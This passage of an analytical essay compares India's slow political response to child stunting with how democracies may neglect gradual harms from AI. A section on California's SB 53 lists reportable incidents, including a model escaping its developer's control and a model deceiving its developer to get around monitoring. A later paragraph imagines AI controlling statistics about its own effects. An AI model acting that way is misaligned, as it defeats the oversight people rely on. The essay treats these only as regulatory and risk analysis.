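Brazil also cut stunting sharply, which Cumming and colleagues attribute to three decades of sustained action on food, health, social protection, water and sanitation. Undernutrition is hard to prevent partly because it requires political attention for so long, through several changes of government. Britain's progress with clean water was even slower. Cities began large water projects in the 1840s and widespread sewer connections in the 1870s, yet London's infant death rate from diarrhoea was still rising in 1900. Politicians who voted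 for the first projects were unlikely to live long enough to take credit for the results.

Within India, stunting is about one and a half times as common among Scheduled Caste children as among upper-caste Hindus, which implies an upper-caste rate of roughly 26 per cent in 2019–21. According to Ashoka University's *Where You Are Born, and Who You Are Born As, Still Shapes*, the economists Ashwini Deshpande and Rajesh Ramachandran compared families in the same state just north and just south of the Vindhya mountains. Discrimination against Dalits is more common to the north. Scheduled Caste children on the southern side were about 0.24 standard deviations taller and 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to be stunted than those on the northern side, according to CEDA's *Discriminatory Social Norms and Early Childhood Development*. Upper-caste children did about equally well on both sides.

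A mountain range is not a random boundary, so the two sides may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But they found the same pattern after allowing for household wealth, and did not find it among poor groups who had not traditionally suffered caste discrimination. The biology of growth is the same on both sides, so it cannot explain a difference confined to Dalits.

### How much difficulty explains

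A comparison with Bangladesh, a poorer neighbour, gives a rough estimate of how much of India's stunting was avoidable. In 2019–21 India's stunting rate was about 33 percentage points above the 2.3 per cent expected among healthy children. Had India matched Bangladesh after 2012, its rate would have been 7.5 points lower, equivalent to about 8 million of its more than 110 million children under five. By that standard, less than a quarter of India's excess stunting was avoidable, and the difficulty of preventing undernutrition may account for the rest. The avoidable share could be larger, because Bangladesh's own governments may have done less than they could.

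The difficulty of preventing undernutrition explains slow results better than it explains low effort. It does not explain why India's public spending on health fell in the 1990s from an already low level, since a hard problem would normally be a reason to spend more. It also does not explain why a supplementary food programme reached so few pregnant women in the two states that badly needed it.

Famine relief was also hard once, and it became routine only after the Famine Commission of 1880 studied earlier failures and wrote down what each official should do. India's governments could have studied undernutrition as persistently. Regularly weighing a national sample of pregnant women requires only scales and a few thousand visits, but in 2015 Coffey was still asking for health workers to do it.

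## What happened when everyday hunger became a political issue

Indian politicians have sometimes treated everyday hunger as urgent, and these exceptions help test explanations of why they usually do not. If hunger persists because it is not news, publicity should be enough to end the neglect. If voters reward only what they can credit to a politician, governments should start with meals and grain and leave drains and advice on feeding until later. If the neglect persists because poor people lack power, change should come where they have organised. If undernutrition is hard to prevent, stunting should barely fall even as programmes grow.

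More than one of these predictions can be true. The predictions about news, credit and power concern what makes a government act, while the one about difficulty concerns what happens afterwards. Drèze and Sen never claimed that newspapers alone could end hunger, so the prediction about publicity tests a stronger view than theirs.

### Hunger beside full grain stores

In the late 1990s the Indian government began to buy far more grain than it distributed. India Together reported that government purchases rose from an average of 20 million tonnes a year in 1991–97 to 40 million in 2001. Over roughly the same period, sales through the public distribution system, the shops where people with ration cards buy subsidised grain, fell from 17 million tonnes a year to 12 million. By mid-2002 the government held nearly 70 million tonnes. Most of this grain piled up during a drought, and the government's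 buying kept prices high for people who were already short of food.

In April 2001 the Rajasthan branch of the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing in part that the constitutional right to life includes a right to food. Newspapers covered hunger much more than before, and reports of starving people in Orissa embarrassed the government abroad.

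The government's first responses did little for hungry people. On 15 August 2001 the prime minister announced a jobs programme worth 100 billion rupees a year. Half of that sum was grain the government already owned, valued at an inflated price, and most of the rest came from renamed older schemes. Officials then sold grain cheaply to exporters. India exported about 17 million tonnes between April 2002 and June 2003, enough to give 227 million people five kilograms a month over that period.

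Governments could still act quickly against famine. Rajasthan had a severe drought in 2002–03, with a state election approaching. According to Drèze, almost four million labourers were working on relief projects and related programmes there in late June 2003. Chronic undernutrition was getting more press attention than it had for years, but it prompted no comparable response.

The one real breakthrough came through the court, which on 28 November 2001 ordered every state to serve cooked lunches in primary schools within six months. It also called for a working childcare centre, or anganwadi, in every settlement. The centres mattered more for stunting, because they serve children under six, while school lunches come long after the first 1,000 days. But more than two years later, by Drèze's account, the order on centres had achieved nothing, while 50 million children were getting school lunches.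 Several states, including Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, had still not obeyed the order on lunches.

Drèze attributes the difference to public pressure. Campaigners in many states demanded school meals, but few campaigned for the childcare centres, and he doubts that the court order alone would have made the states introduce the meals. This doesn't explain why the meals attracted more campaigners. School meals may be easier to campaign for, since the children are already in one building and every parent can tell whether they have eaten. The network of childcare centres did grow later.

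### From a lasting condition to a list of entitlements

Courts can do little to enforce a general right to be well nourished. Drèze gives the example of a girl who is undernourished because her family gives her less than a fair share of its food. He thinks this violates her rights but doubts taking her parents to court would be the best response. The campaign avoided this difficulty by demanding specific things a government could provide, such as lunch every school day or a fixed weight of grain every month.

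This also changed which failures could become scandals. A child becomes stunted over years, so no one can say which day it happened. But if a school serves no lunch one day, that failure has a date, a place and a responsible official, so the parents know about it by evening and a reporter can ask the head teacher why.

The National Food Security Act of 2013 turned several existing schemes into legal entitlements. It promised five kilograms of subsidised grain a month to each person covered and 35 kilograms to each of the poorest households. It also guaranteed school lunches, and food for small children, pregnant women and new mothers. Drèze and other activists wanted the grain ration to cover everyone. Chari recounts that the government's advisory council proposed covering 90 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban, and that parliament settled on 67 per cent of the whole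 population.

The ordinary ration for a family of five is 25 kilograms a month. The labourer's family in the earlier example eats two kilograms of rice a day, or about 60 a month. The Act therefore secures roughly two-fifths of the family's rice, even if wages fall or the market price triples.

People in Tamil Nadu had already protested widely over losing a benefit of this kind. In 1997 the central government restricted cheap grain to households below the poverty line. Tamil Nadu had been selling it to almost everyone, and after the protests the state withdrew the new system within four days, faster than any Indian government has responded to stunting rates.

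However, a missing benefit causes trouble only if people expect it. Drèze reported that schools in Tamil Nadu served lunch even on holidays, and that everyone involved treated a lapse as serious. In Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, schools often served no lunch and nobody made a fuss. Ration shops differed in a similar way. In northern India, about half of the grain meant for poor households seemed to end up on the black market, and in Bihar and Jharkhand about 80 per cent did. In the south, the losses were too small to show up in the data. Drèze thinks this was partly because poor southerners knew what the shops owed them and where to complain.

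Chhattisgarh later repaired its ration system, so these expectations can change. A new state government under Raman Singh extended coverage from 42 to 74 per cent of households and handed the ration shops to cooperatives and self-help groups. It also raised the shopkeepers' commission from 8 to 44 rupees per quintal, which gave them less reason to steal. Within two years people were receiving nearly their full ration. Drèze told Chari that people there had come to see the grain as a right. Singh's government lasted three terms, which fits the view that voters reward a government for benefits they can credit to it, although it may have won for other reasons.

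The Congress party got no such reward nationally. It passed the 2013 Act a few months before a general election and lost badly. This is only weak evidence against the same view, because most states had not begun to apply the Act when people voted.

Legal entitlements tend to cover things that officials can weigh or count. The Act gives people an enforceable claim to grain and lunches, but not to drains or to a health worker with time to teach a mother how to feed a one-year-old. It therefore made it easier to notice when hunger was being neglected, but mainly where the remedy was food.

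### Kerala and Tamil Nadu

Everyday hunger became a political issue in Kerala and Tamil Nadu long before the right-to-food campaign. The 2023–24 results published by the International Institute for Population Sciences show how far the two states differ from the rest of India:

| | Kerala | Tamil Nadu | Maharashtra | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting | 20.1% | 20.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% |
| Wasting | 10.9% | 17.4% | 19.9% | 19.0% |
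| Underweight | 17.8% | 23.2% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| Children aged 6–23 months with an adequate diet | 26.0% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Women who are too thin | 12.0% | 12.1% | 18.4% | 19.7% |

Kerala was already ahead in 1992–93, when 28.5 per cent of its small children were underweight, compared with 53.4 per cent nationally, according to the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2023-24*. The state had elected a Communist government in 1957, and it had strong farm labourers' unions and movements against caste discrimination. Of these cases, Kerala best supports the view that change follows organisation by the poor. But the region's princely rulers had begun to expand schooling in the nineteenth century, before ordinary people could vote, so organisation cannot explain all of Kerala's lead.

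Kerala's recent progress has been much slower. NITI Aayog's *State Nutrition Profile* (2021) puts the state's stunting rate at 25 per cent in 2005–06, 19 per cent in 2015–16 and 23 per cent in 2019–20. It is now 20.1 per cent. The national rate fell by almost 19 points over the same 18 years. Kerala's fluctuations may partly be chance, since the survey measures far fewer children in one state than in the whole country. But even with many newspaper readers, close elections and well-organised labourers, Kerala has nearly nine times the stunting expected among healthy children. The difficulty of prevention and the slow catch-up in height from one generation to the next can explain this remaining stunting more easily than the politics of hunger can.

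Tamil Nadu's history fits the view about credit better. Its school meals date to 1925, and by 1967 its politicians were promising rice at one rupee a kilogram. In 1982 the chief minister, M. G. Ramachandran, extended the meals to all primary schools. The meals have been a lively political issue ever since, and Drèze reports that many observers considered them one of the main reasons for Ramachandran's lasting popularity.

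In Tamil Nadu, competition over visible benefits does not seem to have drawn effort away from everything else, as it could in the simplest version of Mani and Mukand's theory. Drèze thinks the prominence of social questions in the state's politics also gave it relatively good childcare centres and clinics. Perhaps voters who had come to expect a proper lunch also expected nurses to be at work.

Tamil Nadu's results are still uneven. Between the last two surveys, its stunting rate fell from 25.0 to 20.7 per cent, but wasting rose from 14.6 to 17.4 per cent, close to the national rate. South First (2026) reported that almost every birth in the state takes place in a hospital or clinic, while breastfeeding and young children's diets lag behind. Cheap rice and school lunches help a household and its older children, but a one-year-old needs eggs, vegetables and someone to feed her several times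 a day.

### Maharashtra's nutrition mission

Repeated publicity did not end child deaths from malnutrition in Melghat, a forest area in Maharashtra where most people belong to the Korku tribe. The deaths made the front pages almost every year, according to India Together (2004). Politicians visited and newspapers printed pictures, but most people then forgot about it. An estimated 5,000 small children died between 1992 and 1997, and the government and more than 300 voluntary organisations ran programmes in the area. In 2004 the state counted 59 infant deaths from malnutrition, while local organisations thought the number was closer to 1,000.

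Courts have not solved the problem either. In July 2026 the Bombay High Court was still monitoring malnutrition in Melghat, more than 30 years after the first petitions (Mahajani, 2026, *Bombay HC Continues Monitoring Melghat Crisis As Malnutrition, Water Scarcity Persist After*). The Supreme Court has asked governments to respond to a petition about children dying of malnutrition and measles in tribal areas of three states, including Maharashtra. The chief justice called the matter "very serious" (Roy, *Very serious*).

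The reports of 2004 had one lasting result. India Environment Portal's *A government in denial* (2004) reports that the state government, under pressure from the High Court, admitted that malnutrition was killing children, and that the court got the budget for tribal development doubled. State health records showed that malnutrition had directly or indirectly caused nearly 9,000 deaths among children under six in tribal areas since the previous year. In February 2005 the state cabinet approved India's first nutrition mission.

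Publicity had not achieved this in the 1990s, so something else must have helped. D'Alimonte, Clift and colleagues (2016), in *Documentation of Rajmata Jijau Mother-Child Health and Nutrition Mission in Maharashtra*, describe how two departments had avoided responsibility. The health department left undernutrition to the childcare programme, while the department running that programme left child deaths to the health department. Then a voluntary organisation led by the doctor Abhay Bang compared its own survey with the official records. In Melghat it found 96 infant deaths per thousand births, compared with 31 in the records, and severe acute malnutrition in 9.6 per cent of children, compared with 1.2 per cent. The government checked the figures and confirmed the discrepancy.

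Officials also had a remedy ready. In 2002, after earlier reports of child deaths, they had started a campaign in Aurangabad to weigh more children and treat those in danger. Many childcare centres had no working scales, so UNICEF supplied scales and training, and workers weighed almost twice as many children as before. The number of severely undernourished children they recorded fell from 10,705 in July 2002 to 1,251 in December 2004. The true improvement was probably smaller, because these figures came from the childcare programme's own records, which had missed most severe cases in Melghat.

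Nisbett and Barnett (2017), in *Explaining the Reduction in Child Undernutrition in the Indian State of Maharashtra*, also concluded that evidence and the way people presented the problem helped bring about the political response. A death reported in the newspaper gave ministers a reason to act, the survey made the problem harder to deny, and the Aurangabad campaign offered them a way to respond.

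The mission started in five districts with large tribal populations and later covered the whole state. Its staff pressed for childcare centres to fill vacancies and taught workers how to advise mothers on breastfeeding and solid food. They also developed 30-day village camps for dangerously thin children. Few voters could have credited a politician with any of this, and senior civil servants did much of the work. The mission therefore counts against the prediction that governments start with benefits voters can credit them for.

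It does not fit the prediction about power either. Research summarised by India Together found that stunting among children under two from the scheduled tribes fell from 52.9 per cent in 2005–06 to 27.6 per cent in 2012. Children from the scheduled castes and other disadvantaged castes improved much less. Tribal people were not a powerful lobby. An elderly villager in Melghat told a reporter in 2004, "we are not saying that we want rights", and asked only to gather a little forest produce and to fish and hunt.

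Across the state, stunting among children under two fell from 39 to 23 per cent between 2005–06 and 2012, which UNICEF and others held up as a success. The figures for children under five over a longer period are less impressive:

| | 2005–06 | 2015–16 | 2019–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting, Maharashtra | 46% | 34% | 35.2% | 29.5% |
| Stunting, India | 48.0% | 38.4% | 35.5% | 29.3% |
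| Wasting, Maharashtra | 16% | 26% | 25.6% | 19.9% |
| Wasting, India | 19.8% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

Stunting fell faster in Maharashtra than in India as a whole during the first ten years, and more slowly after that. Over the whole period, it fell by about 16 percentage points in Maharashtra and almost 19 nationally. The comparison may understate the mission's effect, because several other states, including Uttar Pradesh and Gujarat, copied it and may have raised the national average. But it gives no sign that Maharashtra gained a lasting advantage.

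Measurement error may also explain part of the early success. A different survey in 2012–13 put wasting in Maharashtra at 34.1 per cent, about twice the 2005–06 rate, while the underweight rate had hardly changed. If surveyors recorded children as taller than they were, stunting would appear to fall and wasting to rise, while underweight would stay the same. D'Alimonte and colleagues suggest instead that children really were gaining height faster than weight, which would also fit the figures.

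Even if the fall was real, the mission may not have caused it. D'Alimonte and colleagues did not measure the mission's effect on nutrition. The economist Lawrence Haddad's list of causes, reproduced in India Together, included economic growth, later first births and higher literacy among mothers. He also noted that the state had doubled its nutrition spending from a low level and filled many vacancies in the childcare programme.

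Vandana Krishna, who headed the mission, has criticised the state's preference for handing out food. In *The Maharashtra nutrition mission*, she wrote that the childcare centres supplied only about 400 of the 1,200 calories a small child needs each day, so most of the improvement had to come from feeding at home. One scheme gave double rations to tribal families with a severely underweight child. Krishna claims that some poor families kept a child underweight to keep the extra food. She gives no figures, but the scheme clearly rewarded families whose children stayed severely underweight.

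### What school meals and cheap grain achieved

School meals brought children to school and improved what they ate. In Rajasthan the number of girls enrolling in the first class rose by nearly 20 per cent in the year after the meals began, according to Drèze. The economist Farzana Afridi tested whether parents in Madhya Pradesh offset the meals by feeding children less at home. She compared what children ate on school days and on other days, and found that between half and all of the nutrients in the lunch were a net addition to the child's diet, at a cost of about three US cents a day.

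A school lunch at age eight comes too late to prevent stunting in the girl who eats it, but it may help her future children. In 2021 the nutrition researcher Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues used national surveys to compare mothers who had grown up with school meals and those who had not. Children whose mothers had been fully covered were 0.4 standard deviations taller. If every child had gained that much, India's stunting rate in 2005–06 would have been about 38 per cent instead of 48, given the spread of heights assumed earlier. The researchers thought the meals worked mainly by keeping girls in school, so they later had fewer children and used health services more.

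The evidence is observational. States such as Tamil Nadu introduced meals early and were better governed in other ways, and statistical adjustments may not remove all of that difference. If the result is even roughly right, it complicates the argument about credit. A chief minister who started school meals in 1982 could win votes for the lunches within a year or two, but the taller grandchildren appeared 20 or 30 years later. Voters supported the policy because of the lunches, which they could see, and so also secured a later benefit that they could not.

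The evidence on cheap grain is also fairly encouraging. The 2013 Act increased the grain subsidy much more in some states than in others, because some already subsidized grain generously. The economists Aditya Shrinivas, Kathy Baylis and Benjamin Crost used this difference to estimate the effect of the extra grain, and found that it reduced stunting, partly because families spent the money they saved on more varied food. They estimated that it kept about 1.8 million children from being stunted, which is a worthwhile gain, but India had tens of millions of stunted children at the time.

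These results suggest that food programmes alone work slowly, especially against wasting. But they do not support the strongest version of the argument from difficulty, that nothing a government does makes much difference.

### Free grain and the people without ration cards

When the pandemic began in 2020, the central government gave ration-card holders an extra five kilograms of free grain a month. In 2023 it ended the extra grain and made the ordinary ration free. Since rice had cost three rupees a kilogram under the Act, this saved a family of five about 75 rupees (roughly one US dollar) a month. The effect on children's growth must be small, but free grain is easy for voters to understand. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a five-year extension of the free ration at an election rally in Chhattisgarh in November 2023.

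Many poor people do not get the free grain at all. The Act covers 67 per cent of the population, but the government still calculates this from the 2011 census. According to Chari, the economist Reetika Khera and the researcher Anmol Somanchi estimated that the Act should have covered 922 million people by 2020 instead of about 810 million. With a population of 1.4 billion, 67 per cent is now about 938 million people, but the grain reaches 791 million, which is 147 million fewer. Some states give cards to extra people at their own expense, so not all of those 147 million go without.

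In February 2025 Sonia Gandhi, the former Congress president, told parliament that about 140 million eligible people were missing out on food rations. The government did not change the quotas. In Tamil Nadu in 1997, taking away an existing ration caused an uproar within days. But a family that has never had a card loses nothing on any particular date, and its neighbours may not know that it should have one. The gap between the number of people eligible and the number covered has grown a little every year since 2011, and like everyday hunger itself, it hardly makes news.

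In 2005 campaigners also won a law that gave every rural household the right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Applicants who got no work within 15 days could claim an allowance. The law made paid work, the old method of famine relief, available in ordinary years. The Congress government that passed it depended on the votes of left-wing parties, which gives some support to the view about power.

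In December 2025 parliament replaced that law. The new one promises 125 days of work instead of 100, but the central government now fixes its spending in each state in advance, and most states must pay 40 per cent of the cost. In recent years, households that took part worked only about 50 days on average, so a higher maximum will help them little if the money runs out first. Parliament raised the number of days, which is the part of the law voters can most easily understand, but weakened the guarantee behind it.

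The new law also provides for a break of up to 60 days a year at sowing and harvest, when farmers need the most labour. The stated purpose is to keep workers available for farming. That should help landowners keep farm wages down, as the power view would predict.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Right-to-food campaign | Kerala and Tamil Nadu | Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity is enough | No. Coverage rose, and the government exported grain | Little evidence either way | No. Melghat was in the news for decades |
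| Benefits that voters can credit come first | Yes. School meals spread before childcare centres | Yes in Tamil Nadu, less clearly in Kerala | No. The mission mainly trained workers and filled posts |
| Change follows organisation by the poor | Partly. Activists and judges led, though left-wing parties helped with the jobs law | Yes in Kerala, partly in Tamil Nadu | No. Tribal children gained most |
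| Programmes grow but stunting barely moves | Partly. Stunting fell, but wasting did not | Partly. Both states have low rates, but Kerala's has nearly stopped falling | Partly. Stunting fell, but no faster than in India as a whole |

The prediction about publicity was the least accurate. Publicity helped start the changes in both the campaign and the Maharashtra mission, so Drèze and Sen are right that it matters. But it led to lasting action only when someone also had a specific demand, such as a school lunch, and a way to embarrass officials who refused it.

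The prediction about political credit best explains which programmes grew large. It does not explain the Maharashtra mission, which shows that a few determined officials can do unglamorous work without much reward from voters. Such work may be more fragile than Tamil Nadu's school lunches, which nobody could suspend for months. The mission went nearly nine months without official approval between its first two phases, and few voters are likely to have noticed.

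It is hard to tell whether politicians act on hunger because the poor are organised or because they want credit, since organised poor people also tend to demand food and jobs. The next census, due to count the population in early 2027, should help separate the two explanations. If the government then updates the quotas, states will be able to issue new ration cards covering well over 100 million more people. If credit matters more, the cards should come fastest where the next election is closely contested, even for people with no union or party of their own. If organisation matters more, they should go first to places where the poor can make trouble and reach migrants and isolated tribal villages last. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates on which districts issue the cards with election margins and union membership.

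Neither result would show how much of the remaining stunting is hard to prevent. A better test is the planned trial in Himachal Pradesh, where ordinary health workers will deliver the package that worked in Delhi. If stunting falls sharply there, Kerala's rate of 20 per cent will look much less like the lowest achievable. If it does not, even a government with strong political reasons to act would still lack a method that works outside a research project.

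## What the Indian record implies for slow harms from AI

Slow harms from AI accumulate through many small changes, with no single event that marks them. Stunting accumulates in a similar way, so the reasons Indian governments neglected it may also apply to these harms.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Harm from AI can come from misuse, accidents or what *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) calls systemic impacts. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators can look for a date and a cause. Systemic harm comes from the actions of many people and companies, without any single acute event. One of Bales's examples is lower wages and higher unemployment as AI takes over office work.

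*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the most far-reaching version of the argument. It argues that people influence governments and companies partly through votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions cannot function without them. An employer has to treat its staff tolerably if it needs them to come back the next day. As AI replaces people's work and judgement, that need shrinks, and votes and purchases may lose their force as well. The paper calls this gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any AI system seeking power.

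During the Bengal famine of 1943, Calcutta's workers, whose labour Britain needed, got rations while villagers starved. After independence, when droughts left farm labourers with little work that anyone needed, governments opened relief works for them. Votes seem to have helped protect people who had lost their economic usefulness, at least in an emergency. Nobody knows whether votes would do the same if most people's work permanently lost its value.

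Accumulative risk ends in a disaster, whereas disempowerment need not. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually make a society more fragile. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Undernutrition similarly weakens a child, who may then die of an infection that a well-fed child would survive.

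Both accounts have critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as it stands. It takes more seriously a version in which AI systems do not seek power but have goals that differ somewhat from what people want, though it considers even this version only possibly plausible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes the broader criticism that both accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that restrains it. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge.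 The European Union, with its stronger social insurance, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

India's history supports only part of this criticism. Labourers' unions in Kerala and the right-to-food campaign pushed back against hunger and won improvements. But India has had elections, unions, opposition parties and a free press since independence, and its wasting rate still fell by less than one percentage point in 18 years. Resistance is therefore likely, as Jedlička says, but it may not target the slowest harms.

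None of these authors compares slow AI harm with famine or undernutrition. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, looks for a historical precedent for gradual loss of control and chooses the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. Automated trading had taken years to spread before it produced those few minutes. The comparison with Indian hunger is therefore an argument by analogy, and nobody has tested it. It is useful only if slow AI harm resembles everyday hunger in the ways that mattered politically:

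| | Famine | Everyday hunger | Missing office jobs | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm produce events? | Yes | Rarely | Layoffs do, but unfilled posts do not | Hardly any |
| Can voters judge the result and credit or blame someone? | Fairly easily | With difficulty | With difficulty | Not yet, as there is no agreed measure |
| Do the people affected have a voice? | A vote, and the sympathy of others | A vote, but little else | Often education and contacts, but no organisation | Yes at first, perhaps less later |
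| Does anyone know a remedy? | Yes | Yes, in closely supervised trials | Only proposals | No |

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in late 2026, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported this gap in *1m+ missing jobs*, citing a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The researchers wrote that employers were creating the gap by hiring fewer people, not by laying workers off.

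The estimate depends on its baseline, as estimates of famine deaths do:

| Baseline | Jobs expected now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The growth path of 2005–19 | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| The level of April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Growth half a percentage point a year slower than the 2005–19 path since 2019 | about 32.3 million | about 0.4 million |

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. About half of the 1.5 million shortfall in white-collar jobs consists of expected jobs that were never added.

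AI is only one possible cause. Irwin and Brown also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their best evidence for AI's role comes from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. This fits the idea that AI is replacing junior staff, although those industries may differ in other ways.

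The gap amounts to about one job in 22, so an office that would have had 22 employees has 21, and none of them has lost anything. A mass layoff has a date and a place, and American law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of one, but no employer has to announce the graduates it did not hire. A graduate who gets no reply to her applications cannot tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. Her position is similar to that of Indian families who never had a ration card. Their exclusion caused far less trouble than Tamil Nadu's withdrawal of cheap grain from people who were already receiving it.

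The number of office jobs can change for so many reasons that voters learn little from it about a government's ability, so it has low visibility in Mani and Mukand's sense. Voters may still blame someone. Jedlička argues that the true cause of layoffs matters less politically than whom the public holds responsible, and Indian voters did punish state governments for bad rain. Such blame can force a government to act, but the government may address the wrong cause.

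People looking for office work have advantages that undernourished villagers lack. Many have degrees, and some have parents who write for newspapers or advise politicians. If Indian editors neglected hunger partly because their readers were not hungry, American editors should take more interest in missing office jobs. Jedlička also expects skilled professionals to organise more easily than earlier victims of automation. However, people who have not been hired have no work to withhold, so they cannot strike as the screenwriters did.

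Efforts to address AI's effects on work have already drawn funding. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for training and other programmes, beginning in four states. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded it. Child undernutrition in India did not draw a comparable response so early.

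The group's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so companies that sell AI have ties to an organisation that helps measure its effects. India has a similar problem, because the childcare workers who run the feeding programme also weigh the children. The direction of any bias is harder to guess with AI, because an AI company might want to play down job losses or to advertise how much work its product can do.

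Nobody has shown that a remedy works at the necessary scale. The economic adviser Gene Sperling, whom Irwin and Brown quote, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Creating 1.5 million jobs would cost $90 billion a year, assuming $60,000 per job. RAISE US's initial fund, about $333 per missing job, may pay for useful experiments but could not pay for the jobs themselves.

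### Incident reports and famine declarations

Declaring a famine committed an Indian government to provide relief, which is why the Bengal government avoided declaring one in 1943. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the duty to report a safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

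The California statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

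A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses largely the same definitions.

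The definition excludes almost all slow AI harm because it requires a "single incident". The missing jobs might represent $90 billion a year in wages, or 90 times the property threshold. But lost wages are not property damage, no single incident caused them, and replacing a junior analyst is not one of the model behaviors the definition requires. Falling wages, children's dependence on chatbots and the loss of political influence fall outside the definition for similar reasons. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the definition might cover the final shock but not the years of weakening before it.

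Incident reporting rules mainly require a company to inform the government, and do not commit the government to help anyone. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries. Journalists and opposition politicians, who are central to Drèze and Sen's account of famine, may therefore learn little about the incidents.

These laws can still protect well against sudden disasters, which is their purpose. The danger is in assuming that no harm occurred in a year without incidents. Sainath gave a similar warning about Indian newspapers that covered only starvation deaths.

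Adding slow harms to the list of incidents would probably not work. A developer that sells a model to thousands of firms cannot know which of them decided against hiring a trainee. Someone would also have to choose a threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests basing thresholds on risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion, and updating them regularly, but leaves their values to later work. Even a clear threshold can fail if ministers put off applying it, as they did in Bihar.

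### AI in the 2026 midterms

Slow harms from AI became an election issue in the United States much faster than everyday hunger did in India. In the congressional elections of November 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

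This counts against the simplest form of the analogy, in which democracies ignore any harm that doesn't cause a crisis. It fits the narrower view that voters respond to harms they can see and trace to a cause. Electricity bills regularly show people what they owe, data centres have known locations, and parents can read a chatbot's messages on a child's phone. Voters were worried about jobs before Irwin and Brown reported the estimate of 1.5 million, nearly three weeks after the vote. But none of the three issues is disempowerment itself, the gradual loss of people's influence over governments and companies.

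An issue can feature in campaigns without deciding votes. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians may act on an issue because they expect it to lose them votes next time.

Raimondo was less hopeful. About two weeks after the election, she said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with the threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). The new Congress will show whether the Indian pattern holds. If it does, Congress is likely to act sooner on electricity bills and chatbots for children than on entry-level hiring, and to do least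 about disempowerment.

### Where the comparison fails

Nutrition researchers can measure Indian children against healthy ones, but no comparable standard exists for how many office jobs a country should have or how much influence its people should keep. A fall in office work could be welcome if people found better jobs elsewhere. Differences between countries may partly make up for the lack of a standard. If Jedlička is right that AI will spread at different speeds under different institutions, researchers can compare the results, much as comparing India with Bangladesh helps show how much of India's stunting was avoidable.

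A more serious difference is that slow harms from AI may weaken people's ability to correct them. Many Indians were too hungry or had too little schooling to do much more than vote, but they could still vote governments out, and stunting eventually fell. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who lose power to AI also lose some of the means to regain it. If AI systems also came to control the statistics and news about their own effects, voters might not learn of the harm at all. Even India's slow progress would then be too optimistic a guide to correcting such harms.

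Other differences make neglect less likely. Slow AI harm may reach most of the population, including journalists, civil servants and other members of the educated class that Sen thought gave chronic hunger a low priority. People can also remember life before the harm began. Because undernutrition was already widespread at independence, few Indian voters had known anything better, whereas an American parent can compare her daughter's search for work with her own.

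The speed of change could help or hurt. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover by AI. Rapid change leaves people less time to accept a bad situation as normal, which Gupta believes happened with poverty in India, but also less time to find a remedy. Bales assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to follow and respond to it. If that assumption is wrong, decades of Indian experience offer little guidance.

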